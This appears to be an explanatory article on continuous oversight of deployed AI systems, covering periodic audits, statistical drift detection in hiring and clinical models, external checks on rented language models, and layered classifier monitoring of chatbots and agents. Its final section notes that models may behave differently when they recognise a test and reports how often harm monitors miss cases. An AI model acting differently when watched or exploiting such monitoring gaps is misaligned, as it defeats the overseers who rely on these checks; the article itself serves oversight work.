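# Continuous oversight of deployed AI systems: real-time monitoring, complaints, incident reports and automated compliance checks

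## Periodic audits and continuous oversight: what each does

Continuous oversight of an AI system means collecting and evaluating evidence about it for as long as people use it, largely by automated means. In a periodic audit, which is the older method, someone independent of the people who run the system examines it against stated criteria at set times. Existing laws use both. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and the European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess high-risk systems and to keep monitoring them once they are on the market. Many governments, auditors and researchers now want more continuous oversight because an AI system can change a lot between audits.

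### What an audit establishes, and for how long

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party searches an organisation's records, technology and claims for evidence that the claims are true, or that the organisation meets the standards that apply to it. For example, a company uses a model to rank job applicants. An outside firm audits the model every January, and the vendor updates it every month. The auditor's criterion might be that the model must shortlist women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men, a rule of thumb from US employment regulation. The evidence is a record of past rankings. In January the model shortlisted 30% of the men and 27% of the women, a ratio of 0.9, so the auditor, who has no stake in the result, signs and dates an opinion that the model passes.

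The choice of criterion can determine the result. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false positives fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair in the sense of being calibrated, meaning that a given score means the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Both claims were correct on the same data. More monitoring would not have resolved the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what to measure.

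The date of an audit also matters because the system can change afterwards. Suppose the July update shifts the hiring model's rates to 30% for men and 22% for women. The ratio is now 0.73 and the tool would fail. The auditor's opinion is still correct about January, but it no longer describes the tool that assesses a woman who applies in August. Results can also change without an update from the vendor. The employer may reword the prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with each application), connect the model to a new tool such as a web search, or start using it for warehouse jobs when the auditor looked only at office jobs. Applicants may start writing their CVs with chatbots, so the model receives different inputs from those the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", though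 this is their judgement and not a measurement.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether the results of an audit of language models' investment decisions still held a year later. The models read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied across 216 combinations, each repeated 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls to each model. Facchini first audited four models in September 2025. A year later, the providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the access route the audit had used. The fourth was still available under the same dated name, but its pattern of bias on identical prompts had changed significantly. It still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the premium was about 80% of its original size. The newer models that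 replaced the old ones also favored these founders, to differing degrees.

So the general finding that models of this type favour an elite education still held after a year, but the number for a particular model had changed, and a regulator who uses a threshold relies on that number. One surviving model is a thin basis for saying how fast audits become outdated. Facchini also did not record in 2025 which model the provider's servers reported using, and cannot say what caused the change. A provider can alter the safety filters or default settings around a model without replacing it, or put another model behind the same name, and the customer may see no sign of either. The providers' own documents promised between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model, which is too short for an employer whose audit has to last twelve months.

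### An idea from accounting

Accountants ran into this problem decades earlier, when company records moved from paper to computers that processed transactions all day. *Continuous Auditing*, a 2018 collection of papers, dates the first research to the late 1980s. In 1989, Groomer and Murthy worked out how auditors could capture relevant information continuously from inside a database. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991, reprinted 2018) described a working system that Bell Laboratories had built for AT&T's internal auditors.

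*CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) describes how the system worked, using telephone billing as the example, and most of the AI versions have the same basic structure. Every day, the software ran tests that an auditor would normally perform once a year. It collected copies of management reports and extracted figures from them: the number of bills due to go out, the number held back because of serious errors, and the total in dollars. It compared each figure with a standard and checked relations between figures, for instance that the dollars billed matched the invoices received, less the failed ones and adjusted for any held over. A figure outside its allowed range set off an alarm, and experience with the system suggested four levels of alarm. Minor alarms concerned the auditing software itself. Low-level operational alarms went to the managers running the billing, more serious ones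 went to the auditor and triggered an "exception audit", and the most serious went to auditors and top management together.

Vasarhelyi acknowledged that setting up such a system probably cost more than starting a traditional audit, and that most organisations lacked the data and experience to know where to set the alarm thresholds. They would have to learn that by running the system.

Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) applied the idea to AI in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*. They define continuous auditing of AI as a nearly real-time electronic system that supports auditors by automatically and continuously checking an AI system against relevant norms and standards. They deliberately left "principles" out of the definition, because a machine cannot check a principle until somebody has turned it into a norm or standard. In the hiring case, "be fair to women" has to become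 "keep the ratio above 0.8". They scored existing frameworks and tools for auditing AI against six criteria from the accounting literature and found that few were directly suitable and many covered only one sector or one kind of problem. The market for monitoring tools has grown quickly since then, but the US standards institute found in 2026 that agreed methods had not kept up.

### Monitoring by management, auditing by someone else

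That finding comes from Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They use "monitoring" for any measurement of a system after it has entered at least partial working use. The definition doesn't specify who does the measuring or who sees the result, and monitoring and auditing differ on both points. The vendor's engineers monitor the hiring model to run it. They can fix what they find, but they also have reasons not to look too hard. An auditor judges the model against criteria and answers to somebody other than the team that built it. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants kept this condition when it defined continuous auditing in 1999 as a method that lets *independent* auditors give written assurance at the time of the events or shortly afterwards.

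The people best placed to monitor an AI system continuously are mostly those least independent of it. Many large companies have an internal audit department. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes such a department as reporting directly to the board so that it does not depend on the managers it examines. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too weak to give outsiders credible assurance. Yet Minkkinen and colleagues expected continuous auditing to suit internal auditors best, because it needs constant access to the system. The survey of auditors by Vadlamani and colleagues found that internal teams typically have full access, including to the inside of the model, while outside researchers can usually only submit inputs and see outputs. Commissioned third parties fall somewhere in between.

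Models bought from vendors raise another problem. Facchini points out that proposals for continuous auditing tend to assume that the organisation monitoring a system also controls it. The employer in the hiring case is accountable for the tool, but it doesn't make the monthly updates and may not hear about them.

As for what to watch, Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, each with a question attached:

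- **Functionality:** does the system continue to work as intended?
- **Operational:** does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- **Human factors:** is it transparent to the people who use it, and of high quality?
- **Security:** is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- **Compliance:** does it adhere to the relevant regulations and directives?
- **Large-scale impacts:** does it promote human flourishing?

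They drafted the categories from 23 papers, then held three online workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 250 participants from government, industry and research, and expanded the review to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme. The results describe what practitioners do and worry about, but don't test whether any of the monitoring works. Operational and compliance monitoring came up less than the other categories in both the workshops and the literature. Participants left some very basic questions open. One asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" and another asked whether continuous really means continuous. Vadlamani and colleagues have since reused the six categories as six types of audit, which suggests that the boundary between monitoring and auditing is still unsettled. The same measurement can probably be used for either,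 depending on who takes it, against what standard, and for whom.

### Replace, combine or ration

The most far-reaching proposals would replace point-in-time reviews with continuous oversight. *Agile AI governance*, a World Economic Forum article of January 2026 by Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga, argues that periodic compliance cannot keep pace with systems that learn and adapt, and that governance must move to "continuous assurance". This would include automated attacks on one's own system to find weaknesses, real-time detection of anomalies, and software agents that assess risk as it arises. The case rests mainly on examples, including a monitoring product from Cognizant, the technology company where Banifatemi is chief responsible AI officer. The article is surely right that a yearly check would miss the July update. But most of the monitoring it describes is done by companies on their own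 systems, and doing it more often does not make it independent. The proposed national observatories and evaluation centres would go some way towards providing an outside check.

Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic audits with continuous oversight according to how fast each thing changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep assessment once or twice a year is enough. A new release or a serious incident should trigger a separate review. They want automated monitoring that raises alerts for the live service's behaviour, its settings and its users' habits, which can change at any moment. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) contains much the same rule, with fresh assessments at planned intervals and after retraining, changes in deployment or the discovery of new attack methods. Facchini also wants model changes to trigger new audits.

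Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI system must be before an earlier audit's conclusion needs a fresh review. If every monthly update to the hiring model required one, the January audit would become twelve audits a year. They very roughly estimate that a basic audit of a frontier developer (a company building the most capable models) costs $300,000 to $600,000, so twelve would cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million a year. Auditing a hiring tool should be far cheaper, but twelve audits would still cost about twelve times as much as one.

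Gomez and colleagues consider the work an audit creates as well as the auditor's fee. Every formal audit involves interviews, document requests, walkthroughs and a list of repairs to track, and it often occupies auditors and the audited organization for several weeks. At an AI company, much of this work falls to the safety and engineering staff whose work the audit is supposed to protect. Auditing too often produces "assurance fatigue", while auditing too rarely leaves weak controls in place that the board believes are sound. Automation removes some of the work because software can supply logs without anyone requesting them, but it requires money up front, specialists whom audit departments often lack, and safe handling of a great deal of sensitive data. The automated checks also need checking, which could lead to an "infinite regress", a concern Gomez and colleagues take from Minkkinen and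 colleagues. Gomez and colleagues rate the costs of different audits as high, medium or low by reasoning from professional practice, without measuring the hours spent.

Their advice nonetheless ends up close to that of Brundage and colleagues: yearly audits for governance and stable controls, more frequent audits for the fastest-moving risks or after an incident, and automated checks where evidence is easy to collect. This combined position looks the strongest of the three, as the hiring case shows. A daily calculation of the shortlisting ratio would catch the July update within weeks, but it would not reveal that the ratio was the wrong thing to measure or that the employee who received the alerts had left in May. A yearly auditor who asked awkward questions might well find out both. The remaining dispute is over how much of each to use and how independent the people reading the daily figures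 need to be.

### From evidence to alert to response

Vasarhelyi set three conditions for monitoring: constant measurement of a process, standards for how it should run, and a chance for management to step in promptly when the process departs from those standards. Vasarhelyi noted that an audit after the fact does not meet them. In the hiring case, monitoring would work roughly as follows. The tool logs every application and ranking, and each night a program compares the shortlisting ratio for recent weeks with 0.8. If the ratio is lower, the program alerts a named person, who first checks whether it is a false alarm, since the ratio can fall by chance in a quiet fortnight with forty applicants. If the problem is real, the employer stops using the rankings, asks the vendor to restore the June version, and reconsiders the applicants the July version rejected. Someone then repeats the test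 to see whether the repair worked and keeps the record for the January audit.

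## Detecting that a deployed model has got worse

The nightly check on the hiring model is unusually easy. The program needs only the model's rankings and each applicant's sex, so it can calculate the ratio the same day. Checking whether a model's predictions are still right is much harder, because somebody first has to find out what happened, and that can take months.

A hospital might use a model to predict, on the day a surgical patient goes home, whether the patient will return as an emergency within 90 days. Before launch, the hospital tests the model on past patients with known outcomes and finds a baseline error rate of about 5%. After launch, the monitoring program receives the inputs (age, diagnosis, test results) and the model's output at once, but the true outcome arrives 90 days later. The program can compare any of the three with the pre-launch test data and raise an alarm when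 the difference passes a set limit. Alarms based on inputs or outputs are fast, but only outcomes show whether the model is making more mistakes.

### What can change, and whether it matters

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, describe three kinds of change that can degrade a clinical model. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to outcomes stays the same, as when a hospital starts operating on older patients. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less frequent, but the patients who have it look the same as before. Their example is seasonal flu. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. For example, the hospital might start sending nurses to patients' homes, so that someone who would have been readmitted last year now stays well.

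Real changes often combine these kinds of shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that an epidemic can make a disease more common while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms.

A common alarm for inputs is the population stability index. The monitoring program sorts patients into bands and compares the share now in each band, pᵢ, with the share at baseline, qᵢ:

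PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Each term is zero if the share has not moved and positive if it has moved either way, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose the hospital's patients get older:

| Age band | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| 60 to 75 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Over 75 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
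| **PSI** | | | **0.063** |

Analysts in credit scoring, where the index is popular, usually treat a value below 0.1 as minor and one above 0.25 as large. These limits are conventions that ignore sample size. With ten bands and 50 patients, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18. With 1,000 patients, the average is about 0.01.

The index also can't show how the change affects the error rate. If the model is wrong about 5% of patients in every age band, the new mix leaves the error rate at 5%. If it is wrong about 3% of the youngest, 5% of the middle band and 10% of the oldest, the error rate rises from 5% to 5.7%. If it does better on older patients, the error rate falls. The index is 0.063 in all three cases. If the nurse visits begin but the mix of patients doesn't change, the index stays at zero however many predictions are wrong.

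Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore think the useful distinction is between harmful and benign shifts. In one experiment they trained a network to read handwritten digits and then fed it distorted images. Some distortions barely affected its accuracy. Only moving the digit within the frame consistently harmed its accuracy, though to a person this is arguably the mildest distortion.

It is hard to say how often models decay. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but cautions that this figure is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade. The combinations came from several fields, and a measurable decline is not always harmful.

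### Adding up small excesses

Once outcomes arrive, the hospital can count errors directly. A weekly error rate is noisy, and a small, lasting rise can hide in the noise for a long time. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, deals with this by adding up the excess:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ exceeds h

Here xₜ is 1 if the prediction for patient t was wrong and 0 if it was right. The allowance k lies between the error rate the hospital accepts and the one it wants to catch. The best value for telling 5% from 8% is about 0.064. Each wrong prediction then raises the sum by 0.936, and each right one lowers it by 0.064. At an error rate of 5%, the sum falls by 0.014 per patient on average and keeps returning to zero. At 8%, it rises by an average of 0.016 per patient until it crosses h. Without the floor at zero, a long period with few errors would push the sum far below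 zero, and it would have to climb back before a later run of errors could trigger an alarm.

A higher h means fewer false alarms but slower detection. A CUSUM left running long enough will raise a false alarm, so h sets how long the hospital can expect to go before one.

### Why weekly tests mislead

A hospital might instead run an ordinary significance test every week and raise an alarm whenever the result is significant at the 5% level. If the model has not got worse, each test has a 95% chance of raising no alarm. The chance that 52 independent tests all raise no alarm is 0.95⁵², or about 7%. The hospital therefore has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and should expect two or three.

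The chance of a false alarm still rises if each test uses all the data collected since launch, though more slowly because the tests overlap. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a standard formula that should be wrong at most 10% of the time. Its error rate stayed within that limit when they checked once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it as new data came in, the share of runs with at least one false alarm soon passed 10%.

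The usual fix is to make every test stricter. For a single year of weekly tests, the hospital could divide 5% by 52 and require significance at about the 0.1% level. But monitoring has no set end date, so there is no fixed number of tests to divide by. One open-ended version halves the significance level with each test, from 2.5% for the first to 1.25% for the second and about 0.005% for the tenth. By then, only a drastic decline in the model's performance would trigger an alarm.

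### Tests that stay valid at every look

Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1940s, and recent methods, such as the confidence sequence, make far fewer assumptions about the data. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one planned moment. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every observation, with a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true value. The hospital can therefore check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time.

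Podkopaev and Ramdas turn this into an alarm. They use labelled data from before launch to calculate an upper limit on the model's original error rate, and add a tolerance for changes too small to matter. As outcomes arrive, they update a lower limit on the current error rate. The alarm goes off when this lower limit exceeds the original upper limit plus the tolerance. If the model has not worsened beyond the tolerance, the chance of *ever* raising an alarm stays below a level chosen in advance, such as 5%. This guarantee holds even if the data keep drifting.

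The tolerance is a policy decision, and it can easily hide a problem. In the simulations, a rise of five percentage points counted as significant. With that setting, the hospital's alarm is not meant to go off for a rise from 5% to 8%, because any rate up to 10% counts as benign.

The method can also be slow to detect a recent decline. When the data may drift, it tracks the average error rate since launch, so a long good record dilutes recent errors. Suppose the hospital discharges 500 patients a week, and the model runs for a year at 5% before worsening to 8%. The average since launch takes another 26 weeks to reach even 6%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one remedy, which is to start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee, which still limits how often false alarms occur on average but no longer makes it unlikely that one will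 ever occur. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another such method to the same problem and shows that the expected delay is shorter when the rise in errors is larger. More recent work on faster alarms includes *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026).

Testing by betting reaches the same kind of guarantee by a different route. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use it to check whether a model treats two groups alike. They imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that the model is unfair. In the hiring case, each round takes one man and one woman from the applicants. The sceptic's money is multiplied by

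1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result)

where a result is 1 for a shortlisted applicant and 0 for a rejected one, and λ is the stake, chosen before the results are known. With a stake of 0.2, the sceptic gains 20% when the model shortlists only the man, loses 20% when it shortlists only the woman, and otherwise breaks even. If the model shortlists men and women at equal rates, the game is fair and the sceptic can't expect to get richer. A theorem called Ville's inequality says that in a fair game the chance of $1 *ever* growing to $20 is at most 1 in 20. So if the sceptic reaches $20, the auditor can reject the claim of fairness at the 5% level, however many times anyone has looked.

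After the July update the model shortlisted 30% of men and 22% of women. At the best stake, about 0.2, the sceptic's money grows by roughly 0.8% per pair and reaches $20 after about 360 pairs. A real sceptic has to learn the best stake while betting, so needs somewhat longer. Chugg and colleagues prove that the time needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap makes detection take about four times as long.

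The four-fifths rule does not require strictly equal rates, but this test does, so even the January version, with 30% and 27%, would eventually fail it. Chugg and colleagues offer a version that ignores gaps below a chosen size. With men at 30%, the four-fifths rule tolerates a gap of six points, and the July gap is eight. The test must now detect the excess of two points, a quarter of the full gap, which takes roughly sixteen times as long. A monitor that enforces a legal threshold may therefore need thousands of applicants to prove a modest breach.

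Chugg and colleagues compared betting with ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Ordinary tests repeated without correction were occasionally faster at detecting unfairness, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. Corrected tests were slower than betting in almost every case. When the researchers switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 rounds, betting still kept false alarms within the promised limit, while the corrected tests sometimes exceeded it. Betting requires data on who belongs to which group, which raises privacy problems. The same mathematics can be used on streams of complaints.

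### How long detection takes

In the hospital example, the readmission model's error rate rises from 5% to 8%, and each outcome is known only after 90 days, or about 13 weeks. The hospital discharges 500 surgical patients a week, of whom 10 go to nursing homes. It runs one CUSUM for all surgical patients and another for those who go to nursing homes.

With h set at 10, standard approximations give a false alarm rate of about one per 25,000 patients, or about one a year for the whole hospital. After the model worsens, the sum rises by 0.016 per patient, and at that rate it would take about 625 patients to climb from zero to 10. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, the average is shorter, at about 520 patients.

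| | All patients | Nursing-home patients, h = 10 | Nursing-home patients, h = 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per week | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| Average time between false alarms | 1 year | 47 years | 1 year |
| Outcomes needed for detection | 520 | 520 | 130 |
| Time to discharge that many | 1 week | 52 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Wait for the last outcome | 13 weeks | 13 weeks | 13 weeks |
| **Total delay** | **14 weeks** | **65 weeks** | **26 weeks** |

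For the whole hospital, nearly all the delay comes from waiting for outcomes, and better statistics could save a week at most. During those 14 weeks the model makes about 200 more mistakes than it would have at its old error rate. For the nursing-home patients, the shortage of data matters at least as much as that wait. Lowering h cuts their delay to six months, but each small group with its own sensitive chart adds about one false alarm a year, so a hospital that monitors thirty groups would get about thirty a year.

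Monitoring only the overall error rate can miss a decline that affects one subgroup. If the model worsens only for nursing-home patients, the hospital's overall error rate rises from 5% to 5.06%, which is too small a change to show up on any chart. Dolin and colleagues describe both identifying the affected subgroup and detecting gradual declines from limited data as open problems.

Hospitals can shorten the wait by using an earlier outcome as a stand-in. Dolin and colleagues mention readmission within 30 days as a substitute for readmission within 90, which would cut the hospital's total delay from 14 weeks to about five. But the relationship between the stand-in and the outcome that matters can change over time. Hospitals can also pay experts to judge whether the software was right. When software reports chest X-rays without a radiologist, there is no radiologist's reading to compare with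 the software's, and *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the software called normal. This gives timely answers, but if serious misses are rare, detecting a change in their rate takes a great many readings.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Acting on a model's predictions can change the outcomes used to check them. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would return to hospital if nobody did anything. Nurses visit all 100 and keep 30 of those 60 out of hospital. The records then show that only 30 of the flagged patients came back, so the share of correct flags appears to have fallen from 60% to 30%. This drop sets off an error alarm, even though it was caused by the visits working. If the hospital then retrains the model on these records, the new version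 may fail to flag similar patients who still need visits.

The bias can also make a model look better than it is. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has no single definitive test, so researchers often identify cases from hospital records. A widely used definition, Sepsis-3, requires signs of organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, which researchers infer from a culture order and a course of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, it can help the patient meet the definition, and the alert is then counted as correct.

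More data doesn't remove either bias. A hospital can run the model silently at first, so that nobody acts on its output, or it can withhold the extra care from a random share of flagged patients, which is ethically difficult if the care works. At a minimum, it should record which patients received the extra care, so that analysts can compare patients who were treated the same way. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops raised the same problem when they asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects drift monitoring.

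### What studies of clinical models have found

The best-known case is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells record software to hospitals. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation covering about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's model scored 0.63. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several external validations. The model may have performed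 poorly at those hospitals from the start rather than decayed, in which case a monitor that compared it only with its own first month would have found nothing wrong.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems after the new version went live. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold for catching 60% ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

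The comparison is imperfect because the new version was sending live alerts while the old one ran silently, and those alerts could influence which patients went on to meet the definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed in line with historical rates at all four sites, which suggests that any such effect was small. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the new version silently. They scored 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital system between March and August 2024 without showing clinicians the results. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. When they counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, an early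 sign that someone already suspects sepsis, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They also calculated the AUROC week by week and found no drift. Less than six months is a short time to look for drift, but over that period the choice of definition affected the AUROC more than time did. A hospital that switched definitions halfway through could see the AUROC change by up to 0.09 even if the model stayed the same.

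Other researchers have tried to monitor models without using outcomes. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate monitoring of a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. Their detector compared the model's outputs on new patients with its outputs on earlier ones. It detected differences between types of hospital and changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. Those changes went along with worse predictions for some patients, including a fall of 0.12 in AUROC for people with respiratory disease. The detector did not flag two hospitals' move to a more sensitive troponin test, which is used to diagnose heart attacks. It also did not flag the COVID-19 pandemic when the researchers analysed the whole period together, but a rolling 14-day window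 showed a shift in April 2020, during the first wave.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring platform on two commercial chest X-ray tools at two National Health Service trusts in the UK. They had no ground truth either. They used each patient's age and sex to estimate how likely the tool was to report a given finding, such as a mass in the chest. They then ran a CUSUM on the difference between expected and actual reports to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a report. They simulated 5,000 runs of a stable tool and set each alarm limit so that about 5% of the runs would cross it.

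Four of the twenty charts raised alarms, although neither vendor had updated its tool during the study. The patients may have changed in ways that age and sex didn't capture, or the alarms may have been due to chance, since twenty charts with a 5% false-alarm rate should produce about one false alarm. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for this. The study was also a simulation on past X-rays, and its authors include staff of Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

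The study's most practical lesson, about how long to keep monitoring data, came from an accident. The platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days, so the second trust's data was gone by the time the researchers came to extract it. As a result, they could report two of their three kinds of monitoring only for the first trust. At the hospital with the readmission model, a 30-day limit would delete each prediction two months before its outcome was known.

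These studies show that hospitals can run such monitors and that the monitors sometimes find real changes, but not yet that patients do better as a result. Most hospitals may not be able to find out, since a review that Dolin and colleagues cite found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Detecting changes from outside

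Hospitals hold their own records, but a customer who rents a language model over the internet sees only its answers. The customer can still look for unannounced changes by asking the same questions at intervals and comparing the replies.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. The share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, but largely because the June version put extra formatting marks around the code. Those marks would have broken a program that ran the code automatically, while a person copying out the code might not have noticed a difference. As with inputs, a detected change does not necessarily mean that the model's ability has declined.

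A fixed set of questions detects only changes that affect the answers to those questions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compared whole samples of answers. Many companies rent out access to models whose weights are public, and a company can save money by serving a compressed copy without telling customers. The researchers collected answers from the rented service and from the original weights, and tested whether both sets could have come from the same model. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed from those of the original weights.

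This test needs long answers, and checking a service against the original model also requires a trusted copy of that model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. Before a language model produces a word or part of a word, it calculates a probability for each candidate, and some providers disclose these numbers. The researchers repeatedly requested just one word or part of a word and tracked the average probabilities. This detected a single step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The method works only where the provider discloses the probabilities, and providers can stop doing so. Vadlamani and colleagues expect methods that need only inputs and outputs to become more valuable as companies disclose less about their models.

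Such a check would have helped with the model in Facchini's audit whose bias changed while its name stayed the same. A customer running the check every day could have dated the change and repeated the full audit then, without waiting a year. The check would not have shown whether the model had become more or less fair. Daily testing at the 5% level would also make false alarms almost certain within a few months, so this check too needs a statistical test that stays valid when it is repeated as new data arrive.

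## Monitoring conversations and agents in general-purpose AI

A customer can learn something about a rented language model by asking it the same questions every day, but the company that runs the model can also see what everyone else asks. The company rarely finds out whether an answer was right, because people use the same chatbot to fix code, plan weddings and ask about chest pains, and it receives no later records, such as hospital records, to check the answers against. These companies therefore mostly monitor for harm, such as a user seeking help with a weapon, a bad reply to someone in distress, or an AI agent (a system that takes actions with software tools) doing something nobody authorised. Tests before release can't replace this monitoring, partly because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,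 2026) finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

### From classifier to closed account

Some monitoring has to happen before the user sees a reply. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company monitors its Claude models with classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as "malware request" or "harmless". Several run at once, each looking for one kind of violation. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the reply altogether. OpenAI, as quoted by SC Media, may also route a suspicious prompt to a safer or less capable model.

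OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a safety report from July 2025, describes two models that together monitor all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to outside tools and final replies. A fast classifier checks whether a piece of text concerns biology. If it does, a slower, more expensive reasoning model assesses whether the text gives dangerous help with a biological weapon, which determines whether the user may see it. Few conversations concern biology, so the second model processes relatively little text.

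The rest of the work happens later, when there is time to compare conversations and ask a person:

| Step | When it usually runs | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on messages and replies | During the conversation | A steered or blocked reply, or a closer look |
| Second model on flagged cases | During the conversation | A blocked reply, or release of a harmless one |
| Summaries and groups of many conversations | Hours or days later | Discovery of patterns that no single conversation shows |
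| Human review | After an automated flag | Confirmation or dismissal |
| Action on the account | Usually after review | A warning, a ban or, in extreme cases, a report to the police |

OpenAI published test results for both of its automated stages. The topic classifier caught 96% of the biology content (its recall), and 74% of what it flagged was biology (its precision). OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately hard examples, including some that an earlier version had missed, and measured 84% recall and 65% precision. Both stages must catch a dangerous text to stop it, so together they would stop roughly 80% of such hard cases. OpenAI chose to favour recall, accepting that the monitors would sometimes block safe work.

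### Why most alerts can be wrong

Precision depends on how rare the harm is as well as on how good the classifier is. Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations, of which 1,000, or one in 100,000, are harmful. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It finds 990 harmful conversations and misses 10, but it also flags about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its roughly 101,000 alerts are correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, the classifier would have to flag only about one in 100,000 harmless conversations, a hundredth of its current rate.

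If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alert, the whole pile takes about 3,400 hours. A second model can cut that dramatically. Say it keeps 90% of the true alerts and wrongly keeps 1% of the false ones:

| | First stage alone | Second stage keeps 1% of false alerts | Second stage keeps 10% of false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 990 | 891 | 891 |
| False alerts | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
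| Share of alerts that are right | 1% | 47% | 8% |
| Harmful conversations missed | 10 | 109 | 109 |
| Hours of human review | 3,400 | 63 | 363 |

The last column is included because the second model has to judge difficult conversations. The harmless ones that reach it are those the classifier has already flagged as harmful, such as a security student's questions about malware. If both models make mistakes about the same kinds of text, the second will confirm many of the classifier's false alarms. The second stage also misses some real cases, so the number missed rises from 10 to 109.

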